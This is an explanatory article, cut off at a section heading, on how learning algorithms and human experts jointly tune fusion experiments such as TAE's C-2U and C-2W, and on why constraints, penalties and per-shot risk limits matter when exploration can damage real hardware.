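# Human-in-the-loop exploration on physical hardware: machine learning, fusion experiments and the risk of a damaging trial

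## What can go wrong when a learning algorithm experiments on a real machine?

Fusion experiments and particle accelerators have hundreds or thousands of adjustable settings, and theory only roughly predicts which combinations work, so operators find good settings largely by trying them. Over the past decade or so, some laboratories have given part of this search to learning algorithms, which propose settings and use the measured results to propose better ones. Often a person chooses, approves or rejects trials as the algorithm runs, which engineers call human-in-the-loop.

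One reason to keep a person in the loop is that a bad proposal from the algorithm can break the machine. In *Achievement of Sustained Net Plasma Heating in a Fusion Experiment*, Baltz, Trask and colleagues (2017) warned that a fully automatic optimizer could easily propose settings that damage the apparatus and delay work by weeks or months. They were working on C-2U, a fusion device at the California company Tri Alpha Energy, and were judging the risk rather than describing an accident.

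### What happens in a shot

A fusion experiment heats a thin gas until its electrons and nuclei separate, forming a plasma, and uses magnetic fields to keep the plasma off the walls. Most of these machines run in bursts called shots, or pulses. For each shot, operators load a set of instructions, fire the machine and study the measurements afterwards. On C-2U a shot lasted about 10 milliseconds, and the crew could take one about every eight minutes, up to 60 in a day. The Joint European Torus (JET), a large machine in England that ran from 1983 to 2023, had pulses of around 10 seconds.

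Preparing a JET pulse was slow. *How to operate a fusion device*, a lecture by a former JET session leader (Belonohy, 2026), describes how the session leader starts from an earlier pulse and edits its settings for plasma current, magnetic field, plasma density and shape, start-up, heating and gas supply. The instructions also include three to five pages of protective responses and up to seven ways of ending the pulse. Operators of ASDEX Upgrade, a medium-sized German machine, have much less to prepare because they program only the steady middle part of the pulse and take the rest from presets.

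Once the shot starts, real-time controllers read sensors and drive the actuators, the parts of the machine that act on the plasma, such as magnet coils, heating beams and gas valves. The operators have loaded some settings as a fixed sequence of commands and the rest as targets, which the controllers stay close to by adjusting coil currents or gas flow. A learning algorithm can therefore either choose the settings between shots or act as the controller during one.

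JET was a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma in a twisted magnetic field. Coils wound around the ring make one part of that field, which runs the long way round the ring. Another coil, through the hole in the middle, acts like one half of a transformer and drives a large electric current through the plasma. That current makes the other part of the field, so if the current collapses, the confinement does too.

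C-2U held a different kind of plasma from a tokamak's, called a field-reversed configuration. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) classes this as a linear device, with no central column and little or no field running the long way round the plasma ring. A current inside the plasma reverses the field from the outside coils and closes the field lines on themselves, like a smoke ring. C-2U made two of these rings at opposite ends of the vessel and fired them at each other at about 300 kilometers per second, according to *Inference of field reversed configuration topology and dynamics during Alfvenic transients*. They merged in the middle within tens of microseconds. The two types of machine fail differently, so damage figures from a tokamak do not apply to C-2U.

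### Why a machine is harder to explore than a program

Exploration means trying settings with uncertain outcomes to learn from them. The objective is whatever the search tries to improve, such as the plasma's temperature or how long it stays stable. A constraint is a limit that a trial must respect regardless of the objective, such as a maximum coil current. Settings can do very well on the objective and still violate a constraint. Baltz and colleagues wanted their experts to be able to reject settings that produced excellent plasma but were likely to damage the machine.

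Writing down the constraints is the hard part. A power supply's rated current is easy to specify, but Baltz and colleagues explain that settings on C-2U can interact in ways nobody anticipated and put the machine in an unsafe state, which becomes clear only when the shot runs. The safe region can also shift when a change to the hardware or procedure quickly alters the vacuum and the condition of the vessel walls, so settings that were safe last week may not be safe now.

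A failed trial in software does almost no harm. A program learning a video game can lose a million times and still start every new game from the same saved state. A physical machine can't be reset this way. If a coil melts, the next trial has to wait until somebody builds another. Even a harmless shot can wear an electrode slightly, so the next shot starts with the machine in a slightly different condition. The C-2U team began each experiment day by repeating a few recent shots to find a reference that still worked.

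### Disruptions at JET

The best-documented damage from individual shots comes from disruptions, in which a tokamak suddenly loses control of its plasma. In the lecture *Tokamak Operations*, Rimini (2026), head of tokamak operations at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, says this took a few milliseconds at JET. The collapse sends electric currents through the metal vessel, and these push against the magnetic field. Rimini puts the forces at about 500 tonnes and says the vessel rolled by as much as half a centimeter. Decades earlier, JET's engineers had found that sideways movements of the vessel had damaged mechanical components. They fitted new supports, but Riccardo, Kaye and colleagues still recorded displacements of up to 7 millimeters in *Asymmetric Vertical Displacement Events at JET*.

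Disruptions also dump heat on the wall. From 2011, JET had an inner wall made partly of beryllium, a light metal. *Overview of damage to beryllium limiters by unmitigated disruptions and runaway electrons* (Jepu, Widdowson and colleagues, 2024) reports that magnetic forces dragged molten beryllium across the tiles at the top of the vessel and over the gaps between them. Infrared cameras recorded glowing droplets falling through the vessel after nine shots. Estimates of the metal lost from the upper tiles range from about 18 to 129 grams. JET kept operating, and crews replaced some of the tiles between campaigns.

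Jepu and colleagues conclude that 29 shots caused most of the damage to the upper tiles. They also note that researchers provoked most of the damaging disruptions on purpose, to study the effects and to test countermeasures for ITER, the much larger tokamak under construction in France. The melted tiles are therefore good evidence of what an unprotected disruption does to a wall, but little evidence of how often an ordinary search for better settings would cause one.

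Exploring new operating conditions can raise the rate of disruptions even when human experts, rather than a learning algorithm, choose the settings. *Overview of disruptions with JET-ILW* (Gerasimov, Abreu and colleagues, 2020) covers 9,686 plasma shots from 2011 to 2016. Excluding deliberate disruptions, 16.1% of the shots disrupted. The rate rose significantly in the last group of shots, which Gerasimov and colleagues attribute to the team pushing for high performance well outside the operating range it had explored before.

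The lowest disruption rate came from a series of 149 nearly identical shots that the team regarded as reliable. Five of them disrupted. In one, copper from a heating system seems to have polluted the plasma. Even repeating those known good settings would therefore have led to a disruption about once in 30 shots. Besides the damage, this makes it harder for an algorithm to learn, because after one bad shot it can't be sure whether the new settings or the machine was at fault.

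The seriousness of these risks depends heavily on the size of the machine. Belonohy recalls that almost all plasmas on MAST, a small British tokamak, disrupted without causing a problem. JET, with up to four times the plasma current, made an emergency gas valve compulsory for its stronger plasmas. C-2U was at the opposite end of the scale from JET. Baltz and colleagues included shots in their statistics once the plasma stored 2 kilojoules of heat, while one of JET's thresholds for the compulsory valve was 5 megajoules, counting magnetic energy as well. Rimini notes that most expertise in running tokamaks comes from small and medium devices, where the risks are modest and experimenters have more freedom to try out AI, but doubts that these devices are the best model for the next generation. An algorithm's clean record on a machine that tolerates failures does not show that it would be safe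 on one that failures could damage.

### A shutdown of more than ten years

Belonohy counts water leaks and falling tiles among the major faults of a fusion machine, and says they often stop operation for several weeks. The National Spherical Torus Experiment-Upgrade (NSTX-U), a tokamak at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, has been stopped for far longer. It had just completed an upgrade that cost $94 million, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. Its last plasma was on June 28, 2016, according to *NSTX-U Project Update* (Ono, Menard and Gerhardt, 2016). That afternoon a sensor showed that water had stopped flowing through one of the magnet coils. *Director forced to step down after Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory reactor fails* (Kramer, 2016) reported that the machine would be out of action for about a year, but it is still not running. A new central magnet arrived in June 2026,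 and Princeton University's *Delivery of magnet bundle to Princeton Plasma Physics Lab* (2026) gives 2027 as the expected start of experiments.

When investigators cut the coil apart, they found insulation that the epoxy resin had never properly soaked and a hole in the wall of a cooling channel (Zatz and Petrella, 2016, *Forensic Analysis of the NSTX-U PF1A-Upper Coil Failure*). Most probably, a flaw in the insulation let current flow where it should not have, and molten debris then blocked the cooling water. Petrella, Zatz and colleagues (2018) later concluded in *Forensic Analysis of Faulted NSTX-U Inner Poloidal Field Coil* that the fault most likely began with conductive material lodged between the conductor and the insulation.

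Hawryluk (2017), in *NSTX-U Recovery Project Review, Status and Plans*, lists four earlier problems on the machine since April 2015 and faults the laboratory's checks on the failed coil's manufacture. The laboratory responded by reviewing every system, which probably accounts for much of the ten-year delay, since replacing one coil does not take that long.

The coil failed because it was badly made, and no learning algorithm was involved. But it had run for about 1,000 shots, never at its maximum design level, so it could also have failed under an algorithm that kept every shot within the design limits. The archived data showed that the coil's resistance and inductance had been deteriorating for months, but nobody noticed until after the failure.

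### Before, during and after

People and protection systems can stop or judge a trial before or while it runs, or judge it afterwards. They have very different amounts of time in each case.

People have minutes to days to review a shot before it runs. JET teams prepared a session weeks ahead and the individual pulses hours or days ahead. On C-2U the gap between shots was about eight minutes, which is enough time for a person to read the proposed settings, compare them with earlier shots and refuse them. But the reviewer has only a prediction of what the shot will do, and the dangerous combinations of settings that worried Baltz and colleagues are the ones that look harmless in advance.

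A person can't react in time to intervene in a shot that lasts milliseconds. Reacting to a signal takes about a quarter of a second, roughly 25 times the length of a C-2U shot. In a pulse that lasts a minute or more, an operator may have time to deal with a slow problem, such as a part heating up, but not with a disruption. Faster problems therefore require automatic systems. Clamps keep each command between a fixed minimum and maximum, and interlocks block or stop operation when the machine crosses a limit. JET also had an emergency valve that injected a burst of gas when magnetic signals crossed a threshold, which ended the shot and lessened the impact on the vessel.

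After a shot, there is time for human judgement again, but any damage is already done. JET's operators checked how far the vessel had moved and how large the force had been, and above a set level they had to call the chief engineer. Judgement at this stage can protect only the next trial. In the Optometrist Algorithm, which Baltz and colleagues used on C-2U, an expert compares shots that have already run, and so can steer the search away from a dangerous region only after a shot has been run there.

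Bayesian optimization, one of the most common learning methods in this field, chooses settings between shots. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the trials so far. The model predicts the result of each untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The method then picks a setting whose predicted result is good, or uncertain enough that the actual result might be good. It can make progress in dozens of trials, which suits a machine where every trial is expensive. Trying uncertain settings is risky, though, because undiscovered limits are likely to be there. But the method proposes only one short list of numbers at a time, and a person can review it before the next shot.

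Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a reward, which is a running score of how well the controller is doing. The finished controller reads the sensors and commands the actuators throughout the shot, often thousands of times a second. People can't approve each command at that speed, so they can only approve the controller as a whole before the shot and rely on automatic limits during it. Training also takes many trials. If it took 100,000 shots, C-2U at its best rate of 60 a day would have needed more than four years of continuous running. Developers therefore do most or all of the training in a simulator, or on recordings of past shots, which is called offline reinforcement learning. The controller's early mistakes then do no damage, but when it first runs on the machine, it has been trained only on what the simulator or the recordings captured.

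## How did experts and an algorithm tune a fusion experiment together?

The Optometrist Algorithm came out of a collaboration that Google and Tri Alpha Energy, now TAE Technologies, began in 2014. The company's chief executive, Michl Binderbauer, told the data center trade publication DCD that his staff tuned its machines by hand, one knob at a time, until about 2010. He said they then got good results from basic machine learning they had read about, and he approached Google to see what specialists could do.

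A standard optimizer computes a score for each trial and looks for settings that raise it. The Google engineer Ted Baltz and his colleagues had two reasons for not building one. The first was that nobody could define the score. Baltz (2017) writes in *So there I was, firing a megawatt plasma collider at work* that even Tri Alpha's physicists disagreed about what a good plasma was. In a later blog post, *Another Step Towards Breakeven Fusion*, Baltz (2021) explains that a plasma that is much denser but a little colder may count as better because it can lead to improvements in later shots. An optimizer that used a score based on temperature would reject that plasma.

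The other reason was that nobody fully knew the limits of safe operation. The team therefore gave both problems to a human expert, who compares two shots and picks the better one, much as a patient at the optometrist compares two lenses. The expert can consider anything in the measurements, including signs of strain on the machine.

### From one shot to the next

C-2U had more than a thousand settings, but the team searched over fewer than 30 "meta-parameters", most of which change a group of related settings together. For example, six valves let gas into the sections where the plasma forms, and each valve has its own pressure and timing. One meta-parameter sets the pressure of all six, and another sets the timing. A row of 17 fast magnets at each end then accelerates the plasma. One meta-parameter stretches or squeezes the whole firing sequence, for example by changing times of 0, 2 and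 4 microseconds to 0, 1.9 and 3.8.

In this way the team reduced 145 settings to 23 meta-parameters, or 29 when the two ends of the machine needed separate adjustment. Most runs used about 20. The particle beams that heat the plasma stayed at their standard settings throughout. Grouping the settings makes the search manageable, but it prevents the algorithm from setting one valve differently from the other five, even if that would work better. It also prevents the algorithm from proposing that one magnet fire far out of sequence. This gives the machine modest protection, though Baltz and colleagues don't present it as a safeguard.

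Each day the expert chose a reference from among fewer than ten repeats of recent shots. The algorithm then took a random step away from the reference, changing all the chosen meta-parameters at once. Voltages and times have different units, so each change is relative to the current value:

new value = reference value × (1 + η × g)

Here g is a random number drawn for each meta-parameter, and η is a step size they all share. With a reference voltage of 1,000 volts, an η of 0.02 and a g of 1.5, the new voltage is 1,030 volts.

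The random numbers come from a Student-t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a bell curve. Baltz and colleagues wanted an occasional long step because they didn't know how the machine would perform far from the reference. A number called the degrees of freedom controls how often these occur, and they set it to the number of meta-parameters. With 20 meta-parameters the effect is fairly mild. About one step in a hundred is at least 1.7 times as long as the median step, compared with 1.4 times for a bell curve.

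After the shot, the expert compared it with the reference and could prefer either one or rate them "about the same". The team defined "about the same" as a 50% chance of being as good if the shot were repeated. The new shot became the reference if the expert rated it better or about the same. This lets the search move through settings that are no improvement but may lead to one. A search that accepted only improvements could get stuck at settings that beat their neighbors but aren't the best overall. Baltz and colleagues compare their rule to the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that deliberately accepts some worse steps.

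The algorithm also adjusts its step size, η, which equals a baseline A multiplied by e^γ. γ starts at zero, rises by α when the expert prefers the new shot, and falls by β otherwise. If the expert prefers a fraction p of the new shots, γ changes by pα − (1 − p)β per shot on average. This average change is zero when p = β/(α + β). The team set β to half of α, so γ stops drifting when the expert prefers one third of the new shots.

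One acceptance lengthens the steps by as much as two rejections shorten them. If the expert accepts more than a third of the shots, the steps keep growing until the expert rejects more of them. In classical theory the best acceptance rate is 23.4%, so the team's steps were somewhat more cautious. The formula doesn't make clear whether "about the same" counts as preferring the new shot. If it doesn't, the reference would move more than a third of the time.

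The computers needed several minutes to process the measurements from each shot, which left only two or three of the eight minutes between shots to work out new settings and enter them. But each proposal depends only on the expert's verdicts so far, not on the measurements, so the team could prepare proposals in advance for every possible sequence of verdicts. The first shot needs one proposal, the second needs two (one for each verdict on the first), the third needs four, and so on. Nine shots need 511, which together with the starting reference presumably makes up the 512 shots that Baltz and colleagues loaded into the control system. The crew ran only nine of the proposals, which took over an hour.

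### The run of September 2015

The team used the algorithm on seven days over three and a half weeks. They ran 150 shots with it, plus about 40 to establish the daily references. Until then, C-2U's plasmas had been stable for a few milliseconds while their ions, the electrically charged nuclei, gradually cooled. At first, the team's only goal was to keep the plasma stable for longer.

During the search, the operator noticed that the total energy of some plasmas briefly rose. Baltz writes that nobody had necessarily expected the beams to do this on C-2U, so it would have been hard to include in a score beforehand. The team changed its goal to finding more of these rises. In the best shot, number 46366, the ions reached 680 electronvolts (nearly 8 million degrees Celsius) after 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 370 in a typical shot. The plasma gained more than 0.1 megawatts for about two milliseconds,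 whereas a typical plasma lost between 0.6 and 1 megawatt.

It was the machine's first period of net heating, in which the beams heated the plasma faster than the heat leaked out. Net heating falls far short of breakeven, the point at which fusion releases more energy than the machine consumes.

The result doesn't seem to have been a fluke. The team repeated the shot once on the same day and twice three days later, and the energy rose each time. They had also found a similar but weaker effect three days before the record shot and repeated it more than ten times.

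### How much better, and compared with what?

Baltz and colleagues report in their abstract that the energy loss rate fell by more than 50%, and TAE Technologies (2017) repeated this figure in its press release. The body of the paper supports a smaller reduction. A typical C-2U plasma lost energy at a rate of about 1,250 per second, so without heating it would lose about an eighth of a percent of its energy every microsecond. In the best shots the rate fell by about 250, to 1,000 per second or less. This is a cut of about 20%, or possibly somewhat more, whereas a 50% cut would have brought the rate down to 625.

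Baltz and colleagues estimate that heat conduction by the electrons did fall by half, from 2,400 to 1,200 per second. This is consistent with the smaller drop measured for the whole plasma if these rates refer to the electrons' own energy. The ions were about four times as hot as the electrons, so the electrons held only about a fifth of the plasma's heat. A drop of 1,200 per second in their loss rate therefore lowers the rate for the whole plasma by about a fifth as much, or 240 per second, which is almost exactly what the team measured. The improvement was real, but the abstract seems to report the halving of one kind of loss as a halving of the plasma's total loss rate.

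The run also can't show how much the algorithm contributed. Baltz and colleagues compare their best shots with typical C-2U shots. They didn't give the experts seven days to search alone, or run an algorithm without experts. The experts might have found the same regime by hand, perhaps more slowly. Binderbauer told DCD that the company later compared people alone, a computer alone and the two together, and that the combination made the fastest progress, but he gave no figures.

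Better evidence comes from the semiconductor industry. A 2023 study by Kanarik and colleagues compared engineers with algorithms at developing a process for making chips. The engineers did better early on, and the algorithms were much cheaper near the target, according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *Virtual Process Game To Benchmark Performance of Humans And Computers*. Starting with skilled engineers, then handing over to an algorithm, halved the cost compared with using engineers alone.

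That contest, however, used a simulation of plasma etching. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the summary of a talk about the study, acknowledges that the simulation was not precisely predictive. No equipment was at risk, so the contest could measure how fast each side reached the target but not how well the engineers would have protected a real machine.

### Did anyone check the settings before a shot?

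Baltz and colleagues call human oversight crucial, partly for safety. But in the procedure they describe, the algorithm generates the settings, the team loads them and takes the shot, and the expert then looks at the result. Neither their paper nor Google's two blog posts mentions anyone vetting the settings beforehand. In an example Baltz imagines, the current has already gone through the electrode when an expert reacts to an impressive shot with "the electrode current was way too high, let's not do that again!"

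Someone may still have checked the settings. The team had good reason to protect a machine that cost more than $100 million, and the settings were in the control system over an hour ahead, long enough to compare them with a list of limits. The expert would have found it harder to check them in the eight minutes between shots, which Baltz recalls went by very quickly because there were so many measurements to look at. Checking each setting against its limits would also not have caught the unexpected interactions between settings that most worried the team.

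The expert's comparison could only stop the search from building on a dangerous shot. After a rejection, the reference stayed the same and the next step was slightly shorter. This protection was weak because the original algorithm kept no record of rejected settings and drew another random direction from the same reference. If a high electrode voltage had caused the trouble, about half of all random directions would raise that voltage again. The algorithm also could not distinguish a dangerous shot from an uninteresting one, since the expert's answer was the same for both.

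The search did have some protection before each shot, because every proposal started from settings that had recently worked and usually moved a limited distance from them. That distance is hard to judge, since Baltz and colleagues give no value for the baseline step A and the steps grew whenever the expert accepted enough shots. They also count it as an advantage that random steps can reach the edges of the operating range, which people tend to avoid. Those edges may well contain the best settings, but they may also contain settings that damage the equipment.

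Baltz and colleagues don't say whether any of the 150 shots caused damage. Even if none did, the risk could still be up to about 2% per shot, at the 95% confidence level. At 60 shots a day, that would mean more than one damaging shot a day on average. To prevent the first damaging shot, the team would have needed fixed limits on the settings or a model that predicts which settings are safe, like the safe sets of later methods.

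Comparing trials afterwards works well enough when a bad trial does little harm. *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023) describes an experiment in which people compared two ways for a robot to hand them an object. The algorithm changed one parameter at a time, in fixed steps, until it found the handover each person liked best. People can easily put up with an awkward handover to find a better one, but not with a fusion trial that melts an electrode.

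### The next machine

TAE took C-2U apart and built a larger machine, C-2W, also called Norman, in the same warehouse. Roche, Gota and colleagues, in *The Optimization of the C-2W Experimental Device for Energetic, Long-Lived Plasma*, describe the Optometrist Algorithm as integral to tuning the new machine in early 2019. By then the algorithm had begun to learn from earlier verdicts, a change that matters for safety.

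Gota, Binderbauer and colleagues (2021), who developed the new version, explain in *Overview of C-2W* that it treats each past shot as a step in some direction, judged better or worse. It then fits a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no answer, to estimate which direction the expert is most likely to prefer. The next proposals are still partly random but favour that direction. A second formula with curved terms helps to show when the search has reached a peak and going further in the same direction would bring no gain.

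In one run of 28 shots, the team adjusted four meta-parameters of the magnetic field to make the electrons hotter without reducing the plasma's thermal energy summed over the shot. The electron temperature more than doubled, and there were no further improvements after about 20 shots.

The most striking result came from tuning the magnets that form the plasma. Over three days, the algorithm found a firing sequence that differed by only 2–3% from a steady one. The crew then spent a day adjusting other parts of the machine by hand before applying the new sequence. On the second shot, the plasma lasted 200–300% longer, according to Gota and colleagues, while Baltz says its lifetime almost tripled, an increase of just under 200%. The manual adjustments probably contributed to the improvement, but the team didn't test the two changes separately. Baltz discloses that Google owned stock and warrants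 in TAE, which gave it a financial interest in the outcome.

If the algorithm has a memory, it can avoid a direction that experts have repeatedly rejected, whether for poor plasma or for danger. But it must first run shots in that direction, because the expert accepts or rejects "the shot just taken", as Gota and colleagues put it. C-2W dealt with the electrode current more directly, using an active control system that regulated voltage and current during the shot.

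### Asking the expert before the shot

With Bayesian optimization, an expert can step in earlier. The simplest arrangement lets the expert override or reject any proposal, as *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) suggests. To save time, the expert can review proposals only when the model's predictions are very uncertain or when several proposals look equally good.

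A veto like this does not teach the algorithm what the expert knows. Many researchers have therefore tried to learn this knowledge from comparisons. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that experts often find it easier to say which of two options is better than to give precise numbers. Learning from comparisons is called preference learning, and it has been used in Bayesian optimization since at least 2010.

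One recent method, HL-MBO, applies it to laser fusion, in which powerful lasers compress and heat a small pellet of fuel. The energy released depends heavily on how the laser power varies over about three billionths of a second. Researchers get only 5 to 10 shots a day, on a few days a year. In *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026) set out to find the best pulse, which they describe with five numbers, in ten shots or fewer.

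HL-MBO starts each new problem with a neural network already trained on related problems, whereas an ordinary Bayesian optimizer usually starts with no information about the problem. The "meta" in HL-MBO's name refers to this earlier training. In this case, the related problems were simulations of laser fusion that used different assumptions about the fuel. The network adjusts its predictions as results from the new problem come in, without retraining.

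A second model, a Gaussian process, predicts how much the experts would like any given pulse and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It was trained on the choices of two physicists, who spent about an hour going through 100 pairs of possible pulses and picking the one in each pair that seemed more promising. To avoid wasting their time on hopeless pulses, the experts first marked out promising ranges, and the program drew the pairs only from these. The later search could still go outside them.

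At each step, HL-MBO proposes two candidates. One comes from the neural network alone, and the other also takes the experts' preferences into account. For both, the expert sees the predicted result, its uncertainty, and an estimate of how much each of the five numbers contributed. The expert picks one, the experiment runs, and the result goes back to the network. According to Luna Gutierrez and colleagues, their physicists used the explanations to check whether a suggested pulse made physical sense, and could override it if it didn't. In the algorithm as they write it out, though, the expert can't refuse both candidates.

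The second candidate depends on a weighted average of the two models' predictions. The more certain model gets more weight, and the experts' weight also shrinks as the search goes on. At step t, it is

V_network / (V_experts + γt² × V_network + V_network)

where each V is a variance, a measure of a model's uncertainty. Here γ is a decay factor that controls how fast the experts' influence fades, and has nothing to do with the γ in the Optometrist Algorithm. Suppose the network predicts a result of 10 for some pulse, the preference model predicts 14, and both variances are 1. With a decay factor of 1, the experts' weight at step 0 is 1/2, so the combined prediction is 12. By step 3 their weight is 1/11, and the combined prediction has dropped to about 10.4.

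Luna Gutierrez and colleagues actually used a decay factor of 0.1, so the experts kept their influence for longer:

| Step | Combined prediction, decay factor 1 | Combined prediction, decay factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.3 |

In the laser fusion test, HL-MBO found the best pulse after 4 samples, while the other methods needed 9. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues describe this as a 44% improvement, but going from 9 to 4 is a cut of about 56%. One of the other methods used the same kind of neural network without expert preferences, so unlike the C-2U run, the test included an algorithm working alone, though it did not include experts working alone.

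The experiments in this test were runs of LILAC, a computer program that simulates laser fusion, and no real laser was fired. To imitate the gap between simulation and reality, the team changed the physics assumptions between the training problems and the test problem. This is a sensible way to test the method cheaply, but a real laser can differ from a simulator in ways that nobody thought to include.

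The method also outperformed the alternatives on five other problems, including finding better superconductors and designing molecules. In these tests, a program replaced the human experts and chose between candidates by looking up the true answers and adding some random error. It also picked a "promising range" that was certain to contain the best answer. Real experts rarely know that much, so these tests mostly show how useful very good advice would be. When the simulated experts picked the better of two candidates only 75% of the time, their advice still helped in most cases.

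### A guarantee against slow searches

Luna Gutierrez and colleagues say their method has a "no-harm guarantee" and call the decay factor a "safety mechanism". These terms are easy to misread when a bad shot could wreck the machine. They mean that bad advice from experts will not spoil the search in the long run. In the formula above, the experts' weight falls toward zero as the steps add up, so the method ends up behaving as if nobody had advised it.

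The idea and the weighting come from Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023). *Looping in the Human* introduced their method, CoExBO, and tested it with human experts on lithium-ion battery design. CoExBO also offers two candidates with explanations, but its model learns each problem from scratch. Adachi and colleagues analyze how bad advice affects regret, the gap between the best possible result and the one the search obtains. They conclude that even deliberately bad advice from an expert could not stop the method from eventually behaving like ordinary Bayesian optimization.

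Even as a promise about search performance, this is limited with only ten shots. With HL-MBO's decay factor, the experts in the example above still have about a third of the weight at step 3 and 8% at step 10. Bad advice can waste several shots before its influence fades. When Luna Gutierrez and colleagues deliberately chose the least promising ranges, HL-MBO did worse than it had with good ones, though it still beat CoExBO and kept up with the best method without human advice on most problems.

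The guarantee does not protect the equipment. Ordinary Bayesian optimization can propose settings that damage a machine, so a method that comes to behave like it can do the same. In the laser fusion test, the team protected the equipment by generating only pulses within the laser's design limits for the experts to compare.

Gradually reducing the experts' influence could make things worse if they are also there to protect the machine. Suppose they keep preferring lower currents because they're worried about a coil. The method treats this preference as a guess about performance and gives it less weight with every step. The expert still chooses between the two candidates, but as Adachi and colleagues note, the candidates become more alike over time, so the choice makes less difference.

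*Principled Bayesian Optimization in Collaboration with Human Experts* describes a later method with a "handover guarantee", under which the number of answers it needs from experts eventually falls to zero. It also has a no-harm guarantee, under which it uses the data to set how far to trust them. Needing fewer answers saves experts' time in battery design, but on a fusion machine the danger of damage doesn't fade as the model learns about performance, particularly if the search is heading toward the edge of the operating range. An expert's warning about damage would therefore have to be a separate constraint that applies in full until the last shot.

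## How can an algorithm be kept from trying unsafe settings?

The simplest constraint that stays in force until the last shot is a fixed range. An engineer gives each setting a minimum and a maximum, and the algorithm searches only between them. A program can also enforce any other limit it can calculate in advance, such as a cap on the combined current in two coils. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review of the field, calls these known constraints. They are easy to enforce because the program can check each proposal before anyone runs it. Clamps similarly limit commands during a shot.

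Fixed ranges work badly when the danger comes from a combination of settings. Suppose two settings each run from 0 to 10, and the machine overheats when they add up to more than 12. Ranges of 0 to 10 would let the algorithm try 10 and 10. The engineer could cap both settings at 6, but that would also rule out the harmless pair of 10 and 2. Limiting the sum would prevent overheating without ruling out safe pairs, but the engineer would have to know that the sum mattered.

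When nobody knows in advance which settings are unsafe, as on C-2U, the algorithm has to learn where the limit is from its own trials. Developers can penalize violations, limit them on average, or require each trial to be safe with high probability.

### Penalties

A penalty takes points off the score whenever a trial crosses a limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that loses 100 points for a collision. The robot may still collide if it expects to gain more than 100 points elsewhere, or if it misjudges what will happen.

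A bigger penalty does not fully solve this. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a penalty that grows smoothly beyond the limit usually matches the true constraint only as its weight approaches infinity. Suppose the score equals the setting x, the limit is x = 1, and the penalty beyond the limit is ρ(x − 1)². The best total score is then at x = 1 + 1/(2ρ), which is 1.1 for a weight ρ of 5 and 1.01 for a weight of 50, so the best setting is always slightly over the limit. A penalty of ρ(x − 1), which rises steeply as soon as x passes the limit, avoids this whenever ρ is above 1. On a real machine, though, nobody knows beforehand how large ρ has to be, and a very large ρ can make learning erratic or too cautious.

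In Bayesian optimization, a fixed penalty for failed trials also creates an abrupt drop in the scores, which is hard to fit with a Gaussian process because the model is designed for results that change smoothly. Many developers therefore model the constraint separately and multiply a setting's expected improvement by the probability that it is safe. But this can still favor dangerous trials. A setting with an expected improvement of 10 and a 30% chance of being safe scores 3, while one with an expected improvement of 2 and a 99% chance scores 1.98, so the algorithm would try the first even though it is probably unsafe.

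This approach, called constrained Bayesian optimization, requires only the final settings to stay within the limits. Some versions allow a fixed number of violations during the search, which might suit a small tokamak that can withstand a few disruptions. Safe Bayesian optimization is designed to keep every trial within the limits.

### Limits on average cost

Reinforcement learning has its own standard way to separate safety from performance, the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. Every step earns a reward. The constrained version also gives every step a cost, and requires the average total cost of a run to stay within a budget B:

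average of (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) ≤ B

A controller can't make up for exceeding this budget by earning more reward. But the budget limits only the average cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) describes a controller that has no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, although one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget. If a cost of 100 means a melted coil, the controller destroys a coil about once every ten runs while still meeting its constraint.

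The rule can be tightened in several ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version that requires the total cost of a run to stay within the budget with probability 1. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget into a limit on each action. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the budget to zero, on the grounds that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable. Since costs are never negative, an average of zero means practically every run has zero cost.

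However, the zero budget applies only to the finished controller, and SB-TRPO assumes that training happens in a simulator or somewhere else that can contain the violations. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) notes that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, typically cannot guarantee that a controller respects its constraints during training.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a limit on an average can also protect individual runs if the steps are scored carefully. Suppose a run has 100 steps and the acceptable risk of any unsafe step in the run is 1%. The method divides the 1% among the steps, so each safe step subtracts 0.0001 from the run's total and each unsafe step adds 0.9999. If the average total is zero or less, runs have at most 0.01 unsafe steps on average. The probability of at least one unsafe step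 can't exceed that average, so it is at most 1%. It takes about 100 entirely safe runs to offset a single unsafe step.

### Why a 1% risk per shot is too high

A small risk per shot adds up over many shots. If each shot has a 1% chance of doing damage, a 60-shot day at C-2U has about a 45% chance of at least one damaging shot (1 − 0.99^60). Over 150 shots, the number the team took with the Optometrist Algorithm, the chance rises to 78%.

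| Risk of damage per shot | 10 shots | 60 shots | 150 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 14% |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 78% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | over 99.9% |

To keep the risk for a 60-shot day at 5%, the risk per shot would have to be below 0.09%, or about one in 1,200.

These figures assume that the shots are independent, which they may not be. If the algorithm's model of the machine is wrong, the same error can make many shots dangerous, so damaging shots cluster together and more days pass without any. Depending on how the risks are related, a 1% risk per shot can mean anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of damage over 60 shots. A laboratory that can't accept even one damaging shot therefore needs to limit the risk of the whole series.

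### How SafeOpt works

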